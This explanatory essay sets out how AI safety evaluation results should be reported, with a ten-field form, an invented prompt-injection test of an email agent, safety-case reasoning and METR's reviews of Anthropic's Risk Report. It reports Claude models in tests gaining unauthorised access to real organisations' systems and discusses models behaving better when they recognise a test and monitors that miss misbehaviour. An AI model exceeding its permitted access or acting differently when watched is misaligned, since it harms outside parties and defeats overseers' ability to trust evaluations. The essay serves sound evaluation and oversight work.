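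A combined score published alongside a profile should come with the range of weights over which the ranking holds. In the example of X and Y, Y ranks first for any weight on refusals below 0.71. A reader who cares more about harmful answers than that can then see that X is the better choice.

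## What an evaluation report should state

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A summary of this result should include the test conditions and the uncertainty, because the 21% rate alone would be misleading. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which it no longer does as standard, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic deploys with general-release models such as Fable 5. With only 43 runs, the 95% interval for the rate is wide, from about 11% to 35%.

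All of those details fit in a short paragraph, and a reader who lacks any one of them could badly misjudge the result.

### A reporting form

An evaluator can record the necessary details in ten fields. Four describe the parts of F(n | B, E, A), and the other six let readers check the estimate and decide whether it applies to them.

| Field | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
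| Claim | The sentence the test should support, and the decision it informs | Readers supply a broader claim of their own |
| System and date | Model version, system prompt, tools, filters, sampling settings, test dates | Nobody knows which product the result describes |
| Behaviour | The written criterion, with severity and borderline cases | Two evaluators count different events under one name |
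| Environment | Users, tasks, languages, data, and where the inputs came from | Buyers assume the test resembles their own use |
| Adversary | Goal, access, knowledge, skill, budget and ability to adapt, or "none" | A weak attack makes a defence look strong |
| Interactions | The unit, the attempts per goal, and the stopping rule | The evaluator can pick whichever number looks best |
| Judge | Who or what decided, its error rates on this system, and the labels behind them | False alarms pass for failures, and missed failures for safety |
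| Counts | Failures, trials, intervals, and groups of similar trials | 0 of 20 and 0 of 20,000 both appear as 0% |
| Exclusions | Discarded runs and withheld information, with reasons | The worst cases can disappear |
| Void conditions | Changes that end the result's validity, and an expiry date | People keep quoting the number after the system has changed |

An evaluator should write the claim first, because the report's other fields depend on it. Batalis recommends asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports, as biologists do with each other's papers. For example, someone who picks Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome has shown less knowledge of Laos than someone who names its capital without help. A multiple-choice score therefore supports a claim about picking right answers but not one about recall, which needs a different test.

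OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses severe risks, notes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has reached that level.

The system field has to identify a version, because companies use models long before they release them. Apollo Research points out that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Such a test may miss problems in the earlier versions that staff were already using. The date matters for the same reason. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, studied AI agents inside four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with the assessment window, 16 February to 16 March.

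For the behaviour field, Anthropic tells its grant applicants to define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, cite evidence that the behaviour matters, and admit gaps in that evidence. The last step is easy to skip. For instance, a team may count every reply that mentions calories to a user with an eating disorder, without saying that nobody has established which of those replies do harm.

The environment field should describe the test as it ran, which may differ from the planned test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the machines online. An evaluator relying on the design documents would have recorded "no internet access" in all four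 cases, so connection logs would have been a better source.

The same episode shows why evaluators should state in the exclusions field how they chose the records they examined. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts in which Claude also had access, including one with a fourth incident, so a report of three incidents in 141,000 transcripts would have been an honest count from an incomplete set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

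A judge may need more than one pair of error rates. Zhang and colleagues built a misuse detector that caught 78% of the conversations flagged by a stronger classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones. A company worried about the most serious misuse should use the second figure. The report should also name the reference that evaluators measured the judge against, which here was another program.

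Listing the conditions that void a result only helps if somebody watches for them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had not noticed earlier, and that the gap retroactively worsened the company's rating for one kind of chemical and biological risk. Any earlier result that assumed the classifier was fully working had become void months before anyone knew. A good form would therefore name the person or automatic check responsible for noticing each change.

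### The form for an invented email agent

Suppose a company wants to release Postbox, an agent that reads and answers its customers' email. The main worry is a prompt injection that makes the agent send a customer's private mail to a stranger. Everything in this form is made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often one hostile email makes Postbox leak mail; informs the release decision |
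| System and date | Postbox 3.1, system prompt 14, default sampling; can read, search and send mail; outgoing-mail filter on; tested 2–6 November 2026 |
| Behaviour | The agent sends any mailbox content to an address the user has not approved. Unsent drafts don't count |
| Environment | Artificial English-language office mailboxes; the user asks for a summary, a reply or a meeting |
| Adversary | An outsider who knows the product but not the system prompt, sends one email and gets no feedback |
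| Interactions | One task is one attempt; 2,000 tasks, a number fixed in advance |
| Judge | A language model; it caught 90 of 100 staged leaks (TPR 0.90) and wrongly flagged 10 of 2,000 harmless tasks (FPR 0.005) |
| Counts | 24 flags in 2,000 tasks, each with a separately written attack |
| Exclusions | 40 more tasks in which the mail server crashed |
| Void conditions | Any change to the model, prompt, tools or filter; a published attack that works better; or 1 May 2027 |

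The judge flagged 24 of 2,000 hostile tasks, or 1.2%. Correcting for its errors gives

(0.012 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) ≈ 0.008, or about 0.8%

The 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.4% if the company treats the judge's error rates as exact. But those rates are estimates, and allowing for uncertainty about the false positive rate widens the interval to about 0.1% to 1.5%. If the company had labelled 400 harmless tasks instead of 2,000 and found two false alarms, the estimated false positive rate would be the same, but the interval would include zero, so the company couldn't rule out that every flag was a false alarm.

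Reading all 24 flags would improve this estimate, and one person could do it in an afternoon. The error rates imply that about 14 of the flags are real leaks and ten are false alarms. If 14 turned out to be real, the estimate would stay at 0.8%, but the interval would shrink to roughly 0.5% to 1.3%. It would still be uncertain how many leaks the judge missed. Staged leaks may also be easier to catch than real ones, in which case the true rate is higher.

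Excluding the 40 crashes could make the estimated leak rate much too low, even though they are only 2% of the tasks. If the agent leaked mail in all 40 before the server went down, the overall rate would be about 2.7%, more than three times the estimate. Somebody should check the logs of those tasks before the company publishes anything.

An attacker can send more than one email. With ten attempts at equal, independent risk, the accumulation formula gives a chance of about 7.5% that at least one succeeds. The company can now write its statement:

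> In November 2026, Postbox 3.1 was tested on artificial office mailboxes against an outsider who hid instructions in a single email and received no feedback. The attack made Postbox leak mail in an estimated 0.8% of tasks (95% interval 0.1% to 1.5%). If ten such attempts were independent and equally risky, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8%.

The statement does not support any of the following claims:

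- "Postbox is 99.2% safe." The test covered one behaviour.
- "Postbox leaks mail in 0.8% of tasks." Every task in the test contained an attack, and most real tasks won't.
- "A determined attacker has a 7.5% chance." Someone who learns from each failure could do much better, and the adversary field rules such people out.
- "Postbox is safer than a rival that leaks 2% of the time." The rival's testers may have used stronger attacks.
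- "Our German customers face the same risk." All the mailboxes were in English.
- "The next version will be at least as good." A new version voids the result.

The sales department will want to use the first of these.

### What current guidance asks for

Most of the form's fields appear somewhere in existing guidance, but each document has its own purpose and covers some fields better than others.

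Anthropic's November 2026 guidance treats reporting as a separate stage, after an evaluation is designed and run. It defines safety evaluations to cover both how severe a harm would be and whether the model makes it more likely. It also distinguishes users who ask for something harmful from users who ask an innocent question with a high risk of accidental harm, such as the right dose of a drug. A report should give separate rates for these two groups, because a developer would fix misuse and accidents in different ways.

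NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models in January 2026. It covers choosing an objective and benchmark, running the test, analyzing the results statistically, and reporting them, so it is well suited to the fields on claims, counts and intervals. Because the draft concerns automated benchmarks, anyone reporting on human attackers will need other guidance for the adversary field.

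STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, first covered tests of whether a model could help with chemical and biological weapons. Developers who follow it report how they graded a test, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how people performed on the same questions. The form above has no field for human performance, which a propensity test like Postbox's doesn't need. A capability test needs one, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a score of 40% on laboratory questions is far below an expert's or well above it.

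How to interpret the confidence interval also depends on the effort made to bring out the model's ability. OpenAI's framework treats the result of a one-off capability test as a lower bound, since users may later find better tools or prompts. A narrow interval around such a score describes how well the model performed with this set-up, and the model may be able to score above the interval's upper end with a better one.

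The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model that could pose systemic risks. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, which is close to the field for void conditions. OpenAI's framework, written partly to meet the Code, repeats this requirement almost word for word. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has also committed to consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

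The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let officials see what the test looked like, which they can't learn from statistics. But if a system fails on 1% of inputs, five random samples have about a 95% chance of containing no failures. To check the judge, officials would also need a sample of the outputs it flagged. For Postbox, an appendix could include all 24 flagged outputs.

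### Two system cards against the form

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the tested system well in its self-harm evaluations. It states which set-up each figure describes, whether thinking was on and which safeguards were off. It also describes the environment clearly, explaining where the imaginary users and their messages came from. One small gap is that the claude.ai system prompt was "near-final", so a late change to it could have altered the rate.

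The card describes the judge's grading as deliberately conservative. Readers can infer the probable direction of the errors from this, but they can't correct a failure rate without knowing how large the errors are. If the judge wrongly failed one in ten acceptable conversations, the 6% of conversations that failed on claude.ai could all be false alarms.

Readers can work out the approximate number of conversations from the published margins. If 60% ± 14 and 94% ± 7 are ordinary 95% intervals, both fit a test of 50 conversations per set-up, with 30 acceptable in one and 47 in the other. The second interval reaches 101%, which is impossible. An exact method, better suited to so few failures, puts the failure rate on claude.ai between about 1% and 17%. Readers are much less likely to overinterpret "47 of 50" than "94%".

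The same arithmetic suggests that the API evaluation used about 2,300 single messages. If Anthropic used the same messages on claude.ai, and they were independent, the perfect score there means the failure rate is probably below 0.13%, which is far more informative than "100%".

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the adversary better. It states how much the company's own testers and the outside firms each knew about the defences, and explains why Astra's better score on the fixed jailbreak test deserves little weight. It also lists what its estimate of chip-hours spent on automated attacks leaves out, which is the kind of information that belongs in the exclusions field.

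The dates matter in Astra's case because OpenAI added protections after its own testers had found jailbreaks. Any rate measured before that change applies to a system that customers never used, and testers had less time to attack the version that followed.

Both cards contain dozens of tests, and a full form for each test would make the cards even longer. But most entries would be the same across tests, so a developer could state the common ones once and list only the differences, preferably in a spreadsheet rather than a PDF.

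### Safety cases: from results to a decision

Even a perfect form doesn't tell the company whether to release Postbox. For that it needs an argument that connects the results to an acceptable level of risk. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power call this a *safety case*. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. They list three kinds of argument that developers typically use for advanced AI:

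- *Inability*: the model can't do the harmful thing.
- *Control*: it might be able to, but the protections around it would prevent harm.
- *Alignment*: it is unlikely to try.

Suppose the company will accept at most 50 leaks per quarter and expects its customers to receive 5,000 hostile emails in that time. At a rate of 0.8% it should expect about 39 leaks, which is under the limit. But the interval of 0.1% to 1.5% corresponds to 7 to 74 leaks, so the test alone doesn't justify the release. Reading the 24 flagged tasks would narrow the range to between 23 and 65 leaks, which still isn't enough because the upper end is over 50.

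The company could add a control argument by making the agent ask the user before it sends anything to a new address. It would then have to test how often users click "yes" without reading. Or it could remove the agent's ability to send mail, which would make this kind of leak impossible but the product much less useful. Every version of the case depends on the figure of 5,000 hostile emails, and the safety test provides no evidence for that figure. If the true number is 50,000, the case fails regardless of what is written on the form.

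OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to a much earlier decision. OpenAI believes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices, and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. A safety case should include such incidents because they can disprove some of its claims. For example, a company that had claimed its test environments were sealed would have to withdraw that claim after finding a model on the open internet.

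OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models develop unexpected complexity at each new level of capability. This doubt seems fair, since an AI developer has to argue about a model that may be only weeks old, without the decades of records that aircraft engineers have about how wings fail.

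Few developers have published a risk limit for a safety argument to meet. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe how each company manages catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria adapted from other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. The scores cover only what the companies wrote down, and they may do more in practice.

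OpenAI's newer framework is more specific about severity, defining systemic risk to include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. For likelihood, it refers to "acceptable levels" and appropriate safety margins. A regulator needs a numerical limit, such as 50 expected leaks, to judge whether an estimate of 39 is acceptable.

Stelling and colleagues want developers to state the most risk they will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, and to apply that limit through pairs of thresholds. If a measured sign of danger passes one threshold, a measured protection has to meet another. For example, if an agent can complete a simulated attack on a company network, its safeguards must withstand expert testers for at least 100 hours. The developer has to justify each pair by showing that it keeps the remaining risk below the limit. Outsiders can then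 check whether the developer complied.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed public attempts at an argument of this kind. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, rests on eight claims. One is an inability argument, that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Others are alignment arguments, such as that severe misalignment Anthropic hasn't noticed is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general. There are also control arguments, that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway. Another claim is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

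Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four sub-claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. It concludes from two of them that unnoticed misalignment is "unlikely" and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If models behave better when they recognise a test, that would undermine the alignment tests and probably also the good record of earlier models, which came partly from similar tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that such evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

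In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

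The reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected a good part of the case for it, which affects how long the conclusion will hold. An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, whereas an argument from strong safeguards might still apply to later models. The form should therefore list "a substantially more capable model" near the top of the void conditions.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and couldn't inspect the company's systems themselves. They describe the review as relatively lightweight.

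METR had more access for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. That section covers the danger that AI could speed up research faster than people can manage. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) went further, concluding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research.

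The three reviews show that an outside reader can add to a safety case by testing the steps between the evidence and the conclusion. A developer under pressure to release a model is poorly placed to do this alone. None of the reviews reported that Anthropic's models were dangerous.

### What developers can't publish

A completely open report could do harm. A list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, and published test questions could end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic also withholds commercially sensitive information, such as details about computing power and training, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Publishing real conversations is also a problem because they belong partly to the users who had them.

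These are good reasons to withhold some things, but they apply to little of the form. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a judge has a false positive rate of 0.5%, that a test had 2,000 tasks, or that 40 of them crashed. Publishing the text of the attacks is dangerous, and publishing the exact settings of a filter may be. The developer can keep a system prompt secret and publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that doesn't reveal the prompt but changes if anyone alters a single letter of it. An auditor who later sees the prompt can then confirm which version the developer tested.

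For the parts that have to stay private, Anthropic proposes giving outside evaluators deep access and letting them publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong and who hold no equity in the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising this work around the developer's claims about its own safety, which the evaluator tries to verify or refute. The report's claim field gives the evaluator a specific statement to check.

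The terms of access affect how much an outsider's conclusion is worth. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says the changes it made after Anthropic's feedback did not alter its conclusions. Under the arrangement announced that month, Anthropic can't veto reports by the METR staff with employee-like access, but it can require narrow redactions. A veto right can do damage even if a company never uses it, because readers wouldn't see a review that the company had blocked.

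METR partly addresses this by publishing a redaction statement. For its November review, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the hidden material. A reader who is told that nothing important to the conclusions is missing can rely on the rest of the report more than one who sees only the redactions and has to guess.

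A report that leaves out evidence should also say whether the omission makes the results look better or worse. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its *Risk Report*, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for leaving them out, since examples of what a monitor misses are useful to anyone who wants to evade it. But the omission gave the public too favourable a picture. One sentence, such as "the omitted examples make our monitoring look worse", would have corrected it without helping an attacker much.

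People outside these arrangements also find flaws, and these can void a published result. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes researchers who keep quiet about flaws because they lack legal protection, or who tell only one developer when many others have the same problem. The paper proposes a standard flaw report and a centre that would pass each report to every affected company. If someone found a hidden instruction that worked on Postbox, the centre could warn its makers and their competitors before the flaw became public. Postbox's makers would then have to mark their 0.8% result as void and run the test again.
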